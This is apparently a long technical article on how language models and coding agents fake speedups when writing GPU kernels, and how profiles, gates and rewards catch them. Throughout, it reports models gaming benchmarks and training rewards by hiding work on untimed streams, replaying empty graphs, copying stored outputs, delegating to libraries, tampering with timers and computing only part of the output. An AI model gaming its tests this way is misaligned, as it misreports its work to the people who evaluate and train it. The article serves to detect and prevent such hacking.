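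In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, the program recorded a CUDA graph but launched the multiplication on a different stream from the one being recorded. The multiplication ran once and filled the output with correct numbers, but the recorded graph was empty, so each replay took almost no time. In a profile, the replays would appear as graph launches with no kernels inside them.

Lin and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, but a programmer could easily do the same by accident, because the library that launched the multiplication wasn't set to use the stream PyTorch had created for the recording. The profile would be the same either way, so it shows that the speedup is false but not whether the agent was trying to cheat.

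Some one-time work is legitimate. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a program for a small three-layer network that rearranged the weight matrices during set-up. The program ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed and used 1.81 times as much memory, but it wasn't cheating, because every call still multiplied the new inputs by the weights. Preparation that depends only on the weights can happen once, as long as the FLOPs that depend on the inputs appear in every call, as they should.

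### Computation done in part

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) trained a language model to write CUDA kernels over several rounds of feedback. The researchers found that a kernel could compute only part of its output and appear correct, because the reference's answer was still in KernelBench's output memory and filled in the rest. They fixed this by running the tested kernel before the reference. They don't report how many kernels had benefited.

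A kernel like this would normally write fewer bytes than the full output requires. If each part of the output takes the same arithmetic, the FLOP count would fall by the same proportion. The softmax with the 283-fold speedup, which wrote only 0.3% of its output, is an extreme example.

Kernels can also shrink the problem. Some kernels in *CUDA-L1* reduced the batch size or the dimensions of a layer. A profile would show smaller launches with less arithmetic and memory traffic, roughly in proportion to the reduction. This is easy to spot if the checker calculates the required work from the original task, but not if it uses the shapes in the submitted program.

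*KernelBench-Verified* describes an unusual kernel by GPT-5.5 for cumulative products, in which each output is the product of all the numbers in a row up to that point. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the product soon becomes too small for a 32-bit number and rounds to zero. The kernel filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped processing each row once the product reached zero, typically within about 150 of the row's 32,768 numbers. It was 4.3 times faster than PyTorch.

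This would be obvious in a profile. A kernel that processes every row has to read 4.3 GB, but this one would read only about 20 MB while still writing the full 4.3 GB.

The study counts this kernel as a hack, which is debatable. Once a product is zero, multiplying it by any finite number leaves it at zero, so the kernel is wrong only if an infinity or a NaN comes later in the row. It therefore gives correct answers on most inputs, although its speedup depends on the ones used in the test. Memory traffic would reveal the shortcut, but someone would still have to decide whether the task allows it.

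Smaller omissions are harder to find. Gemini 3 Flash got a speedup of 1.1 times by replacing the last normalisation step of an image-recognition layer with division by a constant, the square root of 32. This gives the right answer as long as none of the layer's 32 clusters is empty. All the matrix multiplications would still appear in the profile, and omitting the step would only slightly reduce vector arithmetic and memory traffic, which ordinary fusion can reduce just as much.

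### Computation delegated to a library

An agent can also submit PyTorch's own operation as if it had written a new kernel. The company Makora found six versions of this while training GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. The table lists the types from *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, with an inferred launch list for each. Makora built a profiler tool for the model but left testing it to future work.

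| Type | What the program does | Expected launch list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline kernel | Calls the existing operation | Library kernels only |
| Identity kernel | Calls the existing operation, then copies the result with a custom kernel | Library kernels and a custom copy |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | The kernels that do the real work, plus fills and custom elementwise kernels |
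| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards its result | Library kernels and a custom kernel that may do substantial work |
| Ghost optimisation | Contains custom code that never runs because a condition always selects the existing operation | Library kernels only |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it | Library kernels for that operation |

The FLOP count would be at least as high as the task requires in all six cases, so comparing it with the minimum wouldn't catch any of them. The kernel names are better evidence. An unused output is the hardest to detect, because the profile shows that a custom kernel ran but not whether the program used its result.

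These programs rarely gain much speed, since they run the same operation as the reference, but they still receive reward in training. Baronio and colleagues gave each correct kernel a score of 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy of the reference scored 1.3. A correct kernel written from scratch that ran at half PyTorch's speed scored only 0.8, and a failed attempt scored 0. A small model they tried first, with 7 billion parameters, often copied the reference, inherited its code, or added it as a fallback in case its own kernel failed.

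Their stronger model did this more subtly. In tasks that combined a convolution with simpler steps, it wrote a fused kernel for the simple steps and left the convolution to PyTorch. The speedup can be real, but the model has avoided the part most worth improving. The launch list would show a library convolution taking up most of the running time.

Whether delegation is a fault depends on the rules. Lin and colleagues accept programs that use NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries, while Baronio and colleagues gave no reward to any program that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations. A profile can show who probably wrote the kernel, but choosing the right library kernel may be a good solution.

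Reviewers can't always check the source code. Some agents in Lin and colleagues' experiments submitted encoded, precompiled machine code, so that nobody could review it as source. A profile would still show the launches, matrix instructions and traffic. The kernel's name would be less reliable, because whoever compiled the code could have chosen it.

### Computation at lower precision

Some agents did a 32-bit task in 16-bit arithmetic and converted the result back to 32 bits, so the output had the right type and shape. Because some tasks don't need full precision, Lin and colleagues treat this as an exploit only when the error exceeds a tight limit.

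Lower precision appears in a profile as a full FLOP count with too little active time for 32-bit arithmetic. Counters for each type of matrix instruction would confirm the format. If the inputs and outputs stay in 32-bit form in HBM, the minimum traffic doesn't change, although separate conversion kernels would add traffic. A profile can identify lower precision fairly reliably, but the task's rules and the size of the numerical errors determine whether it is acceptable.

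### The traces compared

| What happened to the computation | Launch list | Compute engines | Memory traffic | Would a profile catch it alone? | Basis for the trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never done | Empty, or a trivial kernel | Idle | None, or only a few writes | Yes, if the operation really needs the work | Inferred |
| Done outside the timed interval | All kernels present, but on other streams or after the timer stops | Full work | Full traffic | Yes, if it covers the whole device and marks the timed interval | Inferred |
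| Done once and then copied | Full list in the first call, then a copy, an empty graph or nothing | Busy in the first call only | Later calls move only the stored output, or nothing | Yes, if it includes the timed calls | Inferred, except for the negligible running time of the empty graph |
| Done in part | Normal, or with smaller launches | FLOPs below the requirement | Reads or writes often below the minimum | Large omissions yes, small ones often no | Inferred |
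| Delegated to a library | Library kernels, sometimes with a trivial custom one | Full work | Full traffic, sometimes with an extra copy | Often, from the names, but the rules decide whether it matters | Library names observed in real profiles, the rest inferred |
| Done at lower precision | Similar, sometimes with conversions | Full FLOPs in less active time | Similar, or higher with separate conversions | It identifies the format, but not whether the task allows it | Inferred |

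A program can belong to more than one row. For example, it could delegate a multiplication to a library and run it on an untimed stream. The checker should therefore compare the whole pattern instead of stopping at the first match.

### An unfair baseline is a different fault

A fake kernel inflates the speedup by making its own running time too short, but an unfair baseline inflates it even when the new kernel does all its work correctly, because the reference's running time is too long. The remedy is to measure the reference again with better settings, not to reject the kernel.

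*KernelBench-Verified* identifies this problem in KernelBench's 32-bit tasks. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Turning on a single setting that lets it use the tensor cores in TF32 made the reference more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the tasks. When the reference ran without this setting, a program could appear much faster than PyTorch just by calling NVIDIA's library with TF32 enabled.

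A profile of such a program would show the expected FLOPs and traffic. The reference's profile would show the anomaly, which is that the tensor cores are idle during a large matrix multiplication. This is another reason to profile both programs. Using lower precision than the reference can be either a forbidden shortcut or a sensible setting that the reference should have used too.

The study tested seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on KernelBench with H200 GPUs. Each model made five independent attempts at each task without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. The study then enabled TF32 in the reference and ran every kernel on four sets of inputs: the original numbers and the same numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel that failed on any set counted as incorrect.

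GPT-5.5 had the best results, but its average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. On sequences of operations, the new baseline alone reduced its average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs reduced it only slightly more, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden inputs reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then reduced it to 0.90.

Across all seven models, the baseline alone substantially affected 53 of the 250 tasks, the hidden inputs alone affected 29, and both affected six. Most of the inflation in the average therefore came from the unfair comparison. Not all of the hidden-input failures were cheating. One kernel did all the required work but used a variance formula that loses accuracy when the inputs are larger.

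The corrected comparison may also be flawed. In one task, GPT-5.5 fused the steps after a matrix multiplication and scored 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with the TF32 baseline, but 1.70 times in BF16. The study estimates that the TF32 reference took about 0.95 milliseconds, so at 0.21 times its speed the new program took about 4.5 milliseconds. The study attributes the low score to TF32 making the multiplication so dominant that fusion saved little, but a smaller saving can't explain a slowdown that large.

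A likelier explanation is that the new program's multiplication ran without TF32 while the reference's ran with it. Counting tensor-core instructions in both would show whether this is right. If this happened in many tasks, the 0.88 average understates how fast the kernels could be with the same setting. In BF16, where PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5's correct kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on sequences of operations.

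### The kernels that survived stricter tests

After both corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed the source code of all 453, and both flagged the same six. Some passages of *KernelBench-Verified* describe all six as confirmed hacks, but the researchers cleared two after manual review, leaving four (0.9% of the 453).

The two cleared kernels had fixed loop lengths that matched the task's dimensions. Programmers often fix loop lengths because it lets the compiler produce faster code. A FLOP count would support the decision to clear them, since both kernels do all the work for the specified shapes.

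The remaining four show the limits of a profile. The cumulative-product kernel would stand out because of its missing reads, but it is the most defensible of the four. The kernel that replaced a normalisation step with a constant would be hard to notice. A third kernel, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, started a recurrent network from zeros instead of random numbers, for a speedup of 1.02 times. Its launch list would lack the random-number kernels, but the main computation would be complete. The fourth, by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, did all the work but matched each prediction with the wrong label, which a profile can't show.

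Four is probably an undercount. The judges disagreed about another 42 kernels, of which GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34 and Claude alone flagged eight. The study describes most of the 34 as disputes about unusual inputs, such as invalid values, and the eight that Claude flagged as incorrect simplifications of a type of convolution, with results that happened to stay within the tolerance. These eight apparently compute the wrong thing, whether or not the model that wrote them was trying to exploit the test. Counting them would bring the total to 12, or 2.6%.

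### How often agents produce false speedups

The reported rates range from under 1% to almost a third, but they measure different things. The 32.8% in *CUDA-L1* is the share of kernels that used one loophole after training had rewarded it. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of all submissions their agents made while searching for faster programs, counting every kind of exploit. The 0.9% in *KernelBench-Verified* covers only kernels that had already passed stricter tests, written by models that got no feedback on their scores. These figures are consistent with agents finding more loopholes when they can try repeatedly and see their score, but they don't show that cheating is becoming less common.

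KernelBench-Hard, a separate and more recent benchmark, tests coding agents under those conditions. Its developer's funding proposal on Manifund describes six tasks that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others attempt on NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, H100 and B200 GPUs. The benchmark scores kernels against each GPU's roofline bound, so a slow PyTorch reference can't inflate the results, but the other kinds of false speedup are still possible. The developer also publishes the full transcript of every run, so outsiders can check how the agent reached its result.

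In a companion set of tasks, agents must fuse a whole sequence of operations into one "megakernel". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced what the developer calls the first genuine one, with a single launch and a speedup of 18.7 times over the reference. A reader could confirm the single launch directly from a launch list, but would also need the FLOPs, the memory traffic and a fair reference to confirm the speedup.

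## Building profile checks into benchmarks and training

An engineer who finds something odd in a profile can look at the source code or run another test. But a benchmark may receive more than a hundred thousand kernels, so software has to compare each profile with the expected work and decide what to do with the kernel. In training, that decision also affects how the model writes later kernels.

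### From a manual reading to an automatic gate

A gate is a check that a kernel must pass before its score counts. The benchmark's operator can build one from the manual procedure:

1. When creating a task, store its minimum matrix FLOPs, reads, writes and running time for each set of input shapes, along with any known legitimate shortcuts.
2. Run the numerical tests and the cheap source-code checks first, because they don't need a profiler.
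3. Profile the kernels that pass, covering the timed interval and the whole device.
4. Compare the launches, FLOPs, active time and bytes with the stored values, allowing a margin.
5. Choose an action, and save the profile with the reason for it.

Makora also runs the check that needs less compute first when training its kernel-writing model. According to *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, a static analysis first tests whether the program can reach its custom code. A language model then judges only the programs that pass, with a separate label for new kinds of hack.

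A single threshold won't catch every kind of false speedup. Of the 589 submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected, 259 used lower precision, 134 tampered with functions such as the timer, 100 hid work on untimed streams, and 67 reused a stored output. A minimum FLOP count would mainly catch the last group, about 11% of the total. The other three groups require, respectively, counters for each number format, a second measurement of the running time, and a timeline of every stream.

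The operator also has to decide what happens when a kernel fails a check. They can reject the kernel as incorrect, accept its output but give no credit for its speed, or send it to review and decide later. The table gives reasonable defaults.

| Finding | Action | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program altered the timer or the profiler | Reject | An honest kernel has no need to do this |
| No kernel ran, but the task requires one | Reject | Nothing on the chip could have produced the output |
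| The output is correct, but a library kernel did the work | Withhold performance credit | The speed belongs to the library |
| Matrix FLOPs are below the minimum | Withhold performance credit and review | The kernel may use a valid shortcut |
| The kernel is faster than the time bound | Review | The bound may be wrong |
| The profile is missing or incomplete | Profile again | The profiler may have failed |

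Other benchmarks also vary the severity of their penalties. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, which covers a benchmark of command-line tasks, distinguishes exploiting a loophole from cheating. An agent that exploits a loophole scores zero for that attempt, but cheating leads to the removal of the whole submission.

Requiring kernels to pass a profile check also affects comparisons between chips. *KernelGenBench* (2026) covers several hardware platforms but applies one of its checks only on NVIDIA chips, because the others lack equivalent profiling tools. Its "clean pass rate" counts a kernel if it passes the checks its platform supports, so kernels for other chips face a weaker test.

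### CANN Bench's attribution rule

Huawei's CANN Bench shows that a profile-based rule is possible outside NVIDIA's software. Gao and colleagues give performance credit only if the evaluator can attribute the measured running time to the submitted kernel. The harness takes its timings from the Ascend profiler, which lists the kernels that ran and how long each took. The score and the evidence come from the same run, so evaluators don't have to match a separate profile to the score afterwards.

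A submission may use low-level building blocks, but it may not call Huawei's ready-made kernel for the same operation or move the work to the CPU. On dedicated evaluation machines, administrators can configure the system so that programs don't silently call the preinstalled kernel.

The scoring discourages delegation. For each operation, a submission gets 20 points for compiling, up to 30 for correct outputs and normally up to 50 for performance. A correct program whose running time can't be attributed to its own kernel gets 50 points in total, while a kernel that matches the baseline gets 75. If the hardware limit is half the baseline's running time, a genuine kernel at half the baseline's speed gets 62.5. By contrast, the reward that Baronio and colleagues used scored a copy of the reference higher than a genuine kernel at half the reference's speed.

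Gao and colleagues restrict submissions that use several streams and don't fully rank them, because some versions of the software may not reliably show every stream. The restriction closes the loophole that inflated the first *CUDA-L1* results, but it also penalises legitimate programs that run independent work in parallel. Precompiled code that the evaluator can't inspect goes to manual review.

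The attribution rule checks which kernel used the time but not whether that kernel did the required work, so a custom kernel that copies a stored answer would pass. CANN Bench has other defences against this, including 80 hidden test cases for each operation in addition to the 20 public ones. Gao and colleagues keep the exact triggers for their checks secret, which makes the checks harder to evade but prevents outsiders from measuring how often they penalise legitimate kernels.

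### KernelGuard in live competitions

Baslak and colleagues built KernelGuard to protect GPU contests on KernelBot, a platform where entrants can submit repeatedly. Expert-written static rules search each submission's code for known tricks, and minimum runtimes based on physical limits catch impossibly fast scores. A language-model judge with access to tools looks for other hacks. KernelGuard turns the judge's most confident findings into new static rules, which take less compute to run than the judge and which people can inspect.

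Baslak and colleagues report results from three AMD contests over 32 days. Before they integrated KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. At the earlier rate, the later submissions would have included about 1,414 hacks.

The drop would be too large to be random noise if submissions were independent, but the comparison has no control group, so something other than KernelGuard could have caused part of it. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* announces a qualifying round for three kernels from 6 to 30 March 2026, with a $1.1 million prize pool, and these are probably the same contests. Only the top ten teams advanced. As the deadline approached, weaker entrants may have dropped out, and others may have stopped experimenting and refined kernels that already worked. Submissions also aren't independent, since one agent can submit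 hundreds of versions of the same hack, so the rate could have fallen sharply because a few such entrants left.

The result also depends on who labelled the hacks, which isn't stated in the paper's abstract. If KernelGuard's own rules supplied the labels, any hack that evaded them would count as honest, and the measured rate could fall just because entrants got better at hiding their hacks. The tool's software page, *KernelGuard*, describes an audit mode that takes files of manual reviews and known answers, so either people labelled at least some submissions or the tool's design assumes that they will. The tool has a strict profile that flags more submissions than the default one, so the choice of profile would change the count.

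A better experiment would run KernelGuard on every submission but enforce its decisions for only a random half of the entrants. It would take less work to have reviewers label random samples from before and after the change, without telling them which period each submission came from. At the reported rates, 1,000 submissions from each period would include about 34 hacks in the first sample and 4 in the second. *KernelBot Competition Data* includes the code from three AMD contests, probably the same ones, so outsiders could try this. Their percentages wouldn't exactly match the published ones because the dataset lists duplicate submissions only once.

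### Thresholds and base rates

When hacks are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces many false alarms. Suppose a profile check flags 60% of hacks. At the initial rate of 3.45%, 10,000 submissions contain 345 hacks, and the check flags 207 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 9,655 legitimate kernels, it produces 966 false alarms, and only 18% of its flags are correct. If it flags 1% of the legitimate kernels, it produces 97 false alarms, and 68% of its flags are correct.

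The table repeats the calculation for the rate that Lin and colleagues found and for the lower rate after KernelGuard's introduction.

| Share of submissions that are hacks | Flags that are right if 10% of honest kernels trigger one | Flags that are right if 1% do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.5% | 50% | 91% |
| 3.45% | 18% | 68% |
| 0.37% | 2% | 18% |

If a gate deters hacking, its flags become less reliable. An operator who automatically rejects flagged kernels at the start of a contest may need to send them for review by the end.

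The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate, and it is easier to measure because legitimate kernels are plentiful. If 300 varied legitimate kernels all pass the check, the operator can be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for similar kernels is below 1%.

The test kernels have to be varied. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly attacked KernelBench's evaluation code and patched the weaknesses. The original code accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, but the final patched version accepted none because the patches had blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom CUDA code. The automatic test did not detect this because it used only the reference implementation, which never calls that function. Relaxing two of the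 defences brought the acceptance rates to 98% and 92%, and the hacks in the test set still failed.

A profile gate could fail in the same way if its operator tested it only on PyTorch's reference. The operator should also test it on honest kernels that use other number formats, several streams or faster algorithms. Some drops in the acceptance of honest work are hard to reverse, though. In the same study, patched tests for Terminal-Bench accepted 65% of honest attempts, down from 76%.

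Repeated attempts also weaken a gate. If a check has an independent 40% chance of missing each hack, an entrant who tries five has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. A contest that immediately explains every rejection helps the entrant choose the next attempt.

### Recording kernel launches in Dr. Kernel

People can't review every flagged kernel during training. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write Triton kernels. They ran 300 training steps with 16 attempts per task and up to three rounds per attempt. If their batch size of 16 counts tasks, a full run produces up to 230,400 kernels. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate could wrongly flag up to about 2,300 of them.

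Their evaluation system, KernelGYM, runs one task at a time on each GPU and starts a fresh process for each kernel, so a crash doesn't affect the next test. It compares the program's output with the reference and records which Triton kernels the program launches. It does this in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes because one generated program skipped the real computation in training mode, the default. If a program launches no Triton kernel in either mode, KernelGYM marks it incorrect and gives it no reward.

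This check improves on a rule used to train an earlier model, AutoTriton. That rule gave no reward to code that lacked `@triton.jit`, the line that declares a Triton kernel. Some programs satisfied the rule by declaring a kernel but never calling it. When Liu and colleagues tested the released AutoTriton model on KernelBench's single operations, about 10% of its outputs were hacks.

A launch record doesn't show whether a kernel does a meaningful share of the program's work. Some programs used a Triton kernel for one trivial step and PyTorch for everything else, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. In one example, the model's kernel did only a summation and took up 0.014% of the program's GPU time. In a program where the model had fused most of the steps, its kernels took up 86.15%.

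### Adding the profile to the reward

Liu and colleagues turned this observation into a profiling ratio:

ratio = GPU time in the model's own kernels / total GPU time

They then added the ratio to the reward:

reward = *C* + *C* × speedup + *C* × ratio

*C* is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the speedup is capped at 3. A lazy program that runs exactly as fast as the reference gets 1 + 1 + 0.00014, or about 2.00. An equally fast program with a ratio of 86.15% gets about 2.86.

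They also used the ratio to decide which attempts the model learns from. The training software keeps each attempt with this probability:

*p* = clip((ratio − 0.3) / 0.1, 0, 1)

The clip function replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

| Ratio | (Ratio − 0.3) / 0.1 | Chance of being kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.014% | −3.00 | 0% |
| 35% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 86.15% | 5.62 | 100% |

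If a profile check might be wrong, discarding the attempt is a milder response than giving it a reward of zero. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task, so a zero teaches the model to avoid similar programs, while a discarded attempt teaches it nothing.

### What the training runs showed

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on an 8-billion-parameter model, using KernelBench's sequences of operations. They scored every version with the hacking check, including the one trained without it. For that version, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped improving after about 50 training steps. After that, the model was presumably learning to write programs that earned reward in training but failed the stricter evaluation.

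With the check, this share kept rising, but the share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch levelled off after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues first suspected that unstable training was the cause. The software that generated kernels and the software that updated the model sometimes assigned different probabilities to the same text, so they discarded the attempts where the probabilities differed. Training became steadier, but the share of faster kernels didn't rise. It rose substantially only after they added the profiling ratio to the reward and introduced the sampling rule. Replacing this gradual rule with a hard cutoff at 0.3 gave worse results, though still better than using neither profile signal.

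During training of the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of hacks on these tasks fell from about 20% to 3%. KernelGYM's own check produced these figures, so they leave out any hack that launches a Triton kernel.

The final model reached the 1.2-times speedup threshold on 25.6% of its attempts, close to the 28.6% that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5. Against torch.compile, PyTorch's optimising compiler, it did so on only 1.9%, and GPT-5 on 3.6%. The compiler automatically fuses many operations, and most of the successful kernels had probably done the same. The profile signals led the model to replace more of the program, but they couldn't correct for a slow baseline.

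*Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, also reports lazy optimisation, in a model rewarded only for correctness and speedup. HIP is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct kernels for sequences of operations from 13% to 60%, but the kernels usually fused the quick steps and left the slow ones to PyTorch. None achieved a large speedup. The researchers suggest adding profiler signals to the reward.

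That may not be enough for a small model. In Liu and colleagues' 86.15% example, PyTorch still ran a convolution because their models couldn't write one that competed with NVIDIA's library.

### Coverage of running time is not correctness

The ratio measures the share of GPU time spent in the model's kernels, but not what those kernels compute. If a program's only kernel copies a stored answer, its ratio is 100%. A program that calls PyTorch's ReLU and then copies the result with its own kernel has a ratio of about 50%, since both steps move the same amount of data, and the sampling rule would always keep that program.

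A good kernel can also have a low ratio. Suppose a program has two steps that each take half of the reference's time, and the model makes one of them ten times faster. The whole program is 1.82 times as fast, but the model's kernel accounts for only 9% of the remaining time, so the sampling rule discards it. If the model had replaced the same step with a kernel no faster than PyTorch's, the ratio would have been 50% and the rule would have kept it. Measuring the share of the reference's time taken by the replaced steps would avoid this, but the harness would need a record of which steps each kernel replaced.

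Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, check the source code instead of the profile. A program gets a reward only if a rule-based check and a language model both accept that its own Triton kernels do the main computation. Liu and colleagues, who require only that a Triton kernel runs, tested AutoTriton on KernelBench's sequences of operations and found that 30.6% of its programs were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Woo and colleagues gave AutoTriton ten attempts at each of the same tasks, and it solved 94% of them under ordinary tests but 1% under their stricter rule. The two studies' settings differ, but most of the gap probably comes from programs that run a minor Triton kernel and leave the main operation to PyTorch.

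A strict gate in training doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid forbidden shortcuts on other kinds of tasks. Woo and colleagues trained their models only on single operations. On those, one version solved 81% of tasks under ordinary tests and 78% under the strict rule, so it rarely depended on forbidden shortcuts. On sequences of operations, it solved 77% under ordinary tests but only 23% under the strict rule.

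### Optimisation pressure on profile signals

When a profile signal becomes part of the reward, the model may learn to raise the signal without writing better kernels. This happened with a source-code rule in AutoTriton, where the model wrote kernels that were never called. Liu and colleagues argue that their ratio is safer because it can't exceed 1, so the speedup dominates the reward and the model gains nothing by covering more of the program with slow code.

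Their formula only partly supports this. Suppose PyTorch's convolution takes 90% of the reference's time, and the model replaces the remaining steps with a kernel that runs twice as fast. The speedup is 1.05, the ratio is 5% and the reward is 2.11. A program that does everything in its own kernels has a ratio of 100%, so it gets a higher reward unless it is more than nine times slower than PyTorch. The sampling rule makes the imbalance worse by discarding the faster program. The published results don't show the model moving towards slow kernels, but this incentive might cause that in a longer training run or with a stronger model.

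Adding useless work to a kernel is less rewarding. As long as the rest of the program takes no longer than the reference, the extra time lowers the speedup by at least as much as it raises the ratio. The exception is a program more than three times as fast as the reference, which can waste some time in its own kernels without lowering its capped speedup.

Rewarding high tensor-engine utilisation would be riskier, because a model can raise it by multiplying meaningless numbers. A minimum FLOP count is harder to exploit. To pass on the large NKIBench multiplication described earlier, a fake kernel would have to do the full amount of arithmetic on dummy numbers, which would limit its false speedup to about 1.63 times, the same limit that the roofline bound sets. Once a model has learned to fake the arithmetic, the FLOP count therefore adds little on this task beyond what a simple minimum runtime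 would catch.

A pass-or-fail gate creates less of this pressure than a reward that rises with the signal, because exceeding the threshold brings no extra reward. Using the signal only for audits reduces the pressure further. *KernelBench-Verified* had two language models review the kernels, with "uncertain" as a possible label. The review took place only after scoring, so the kernels' writers couldn't adapt to the verdicts.

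Relying on audits alone can let exploits persist, however. Hari and colleagues observed that once an agent had gamed the test in one attempt, its later attempts tended to reuse the exploit. The run without KernelGYM's hacking check also suggests that a model can waste most of its training if nothing stops hacks early. No published experiment appears to compare training on a profile signal with reserving the same signal for audits.

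A sensible compromise is to use a few hard-to-fake checks during training and to audit a random sample of kernels with signals that are never part of the reward. If more kernels pass the training checks but the audit finds at least as many hacks as before, the model is probably learning to satisfy the checks. The audit can also lose its independence if developers keep choosing the model version with the best audit results, because this selects for kernels that pass the audit, whether or not they do the intended computation.

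Agents can also use profiles to guide their optimization of kernels. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* feeds GPU performance signals back to a group of agents so that they can find bottlenecks. On KernelBench's 100 single operations, its kernels ran 2.02 times as fast as those from earlier versions of the system. The signals don't have to be part of the score, but an agent that sees them also learns what the profile of a kernel that does the intended computation looks like, so the operator could show the agent some counters and keep others for the audit.

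## What a profile cannot show and the tests that fill the gap

A hardware profile shows how much work a chip did and where, but not whether it was the right work. The counters go up by the same amount whichever numbers the tensor engine multiplies. A kernel that reads the wrong row or uses the wrong constant can have a normal profile, so a checker also has to test the kernel's output.

### A wrong softmax with a normal profile

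The softmax kernel with the 1.741x speedup treated every 1,024-element chunk as a whole row, but it would probably have passed a profile check. Agarwal and colleagues published no profile of it, but its work is easy to calculate. Like a correct kernel, it took the exponential of all 1.61 billion elements and divided each result by a sum. It also had to read 3.2 GB and write 3.2 GB, the minimum for this task.

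If anything, the profile would look unusually good. A whole row is 786 KB, more than one of the A100's streaming multiprocessors can hold, so a simple correct kernel reads each row two or three times. A chunk is only 2 KB, so the faulty kernel could read it once and keep it on the chip. That alone would make it 1.5 to 2 times faster, which fits the measured speedup. The missing reads might make a checker suspicious, but a well-designed correct kernel can also avoid them by spreading each row over several multiprocessors. Adding up one row of the output would reveal the fault, because the sum should be 1 and isn't.

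Measurements of the compiled code have the same weakness. *Static PTX Metrics Track Structural Kernel Regressions but Miss Semantic Ones* (Sarkar, 2026) compared nine correct Triton kernels with versions that contained a deliberate bug. PTX is the assembly-like code that NVIDIA's software translates for each GPU. Seven of the bugs changed the number of instructions or registers in the PTX. The other two only replaced one constant with another, and the counts stayed the same on all five types of GPU tested. In one of these two, a softmax filled the positions beyond the end of a row with 0 instead of minus infinity, so the padding added to the row's sum.

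Sarkar reports that the correct and faulty softmax kernels compiled to byte-identical PTX. If so, they must give the same output for the same arguments, and the bug presumably appears only at row lengths that need padding, which this compiled version didn't handle. The result for the counts doesn't depend on the PTX being identical, since changing a constant needn't add or remove an instruction. Running times didn't reliably distinguish correct kernels from faulty ones either. The kernels took only about 0.1 milliseconds, and the difference between a correct kernel and its faulty version ranged from −50% to +122%, mostly because of noise on one shared machine.

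Another of Sarkar's bugs did change the code, but a profile might still miss it. A matrix multiplication kernel overwrote its running total instead of adding to it, so only the last products reached the output. The compiled code had eight fewer instructions, but on four of the five GPUs the running time changed by about 3% or less. The kernel probably still did all the multiplications and discarded most of the results, in which case its FLOP count would be correct.

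### Why an output of zeros can pass

KernelBench's tolerance *t* is 0.01 for BF16 numbers, so an output of zero passes if the correct value is smaller than about 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues examined 60 of the benchmark's single-operation tasks and found four in which every correct output value is that small.

| Task | Largest correct value | Zeros pass in BF16 (*t* = 0.01) | Zeros pass in FP32 (*t* = 0.0001) |
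| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum along one dimension | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
| L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

Softmax is the extreme case because the 393,216 entries in each row sum to 1, so they average only 0.0000025. A smaller tolerance wouldn't solve the problem. It would have to be below 0.000004 to reject zeros here, and that would reject correct kernels on other tasks, because rounding a number between 1 and 2 to BF16 can alone change it by almost 0.004.

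Agarwal and colleagues therefore measure the error relative to the size of the correct output:

relative error = ‖output − reference‖ / ‖reference‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A kernel passes if its relative error is below 0.02 and its largest single error is below 5% of the largest correct value. An output of all zeros has a relative error of exactly 1 on every task, however small the correct values are. The chunked softmax's values are about 384 times the correct ones, so its relative error is about 383.

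They also compare the fraction of the output that the kernel wrote with the fraction of non-zero entries in the reference, which exposes the 283x softmax. They then test invariants, which are properties that every correct output has, such as each row of a softmax summing to 1 or a normalised vector having length 1. These tests need no reference output, but they can't replace measuring the relative error. A kernel that writes 1/393,216 everywhere passes the row-sum test, although its relative error on this task would be about 28%.

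Agarwal and colleagues write that any one of these three checks detects both of their false softmax kernels. That seems wrong for the check on the fraction of output written, because the chunked kernel appears to have written its whole output.

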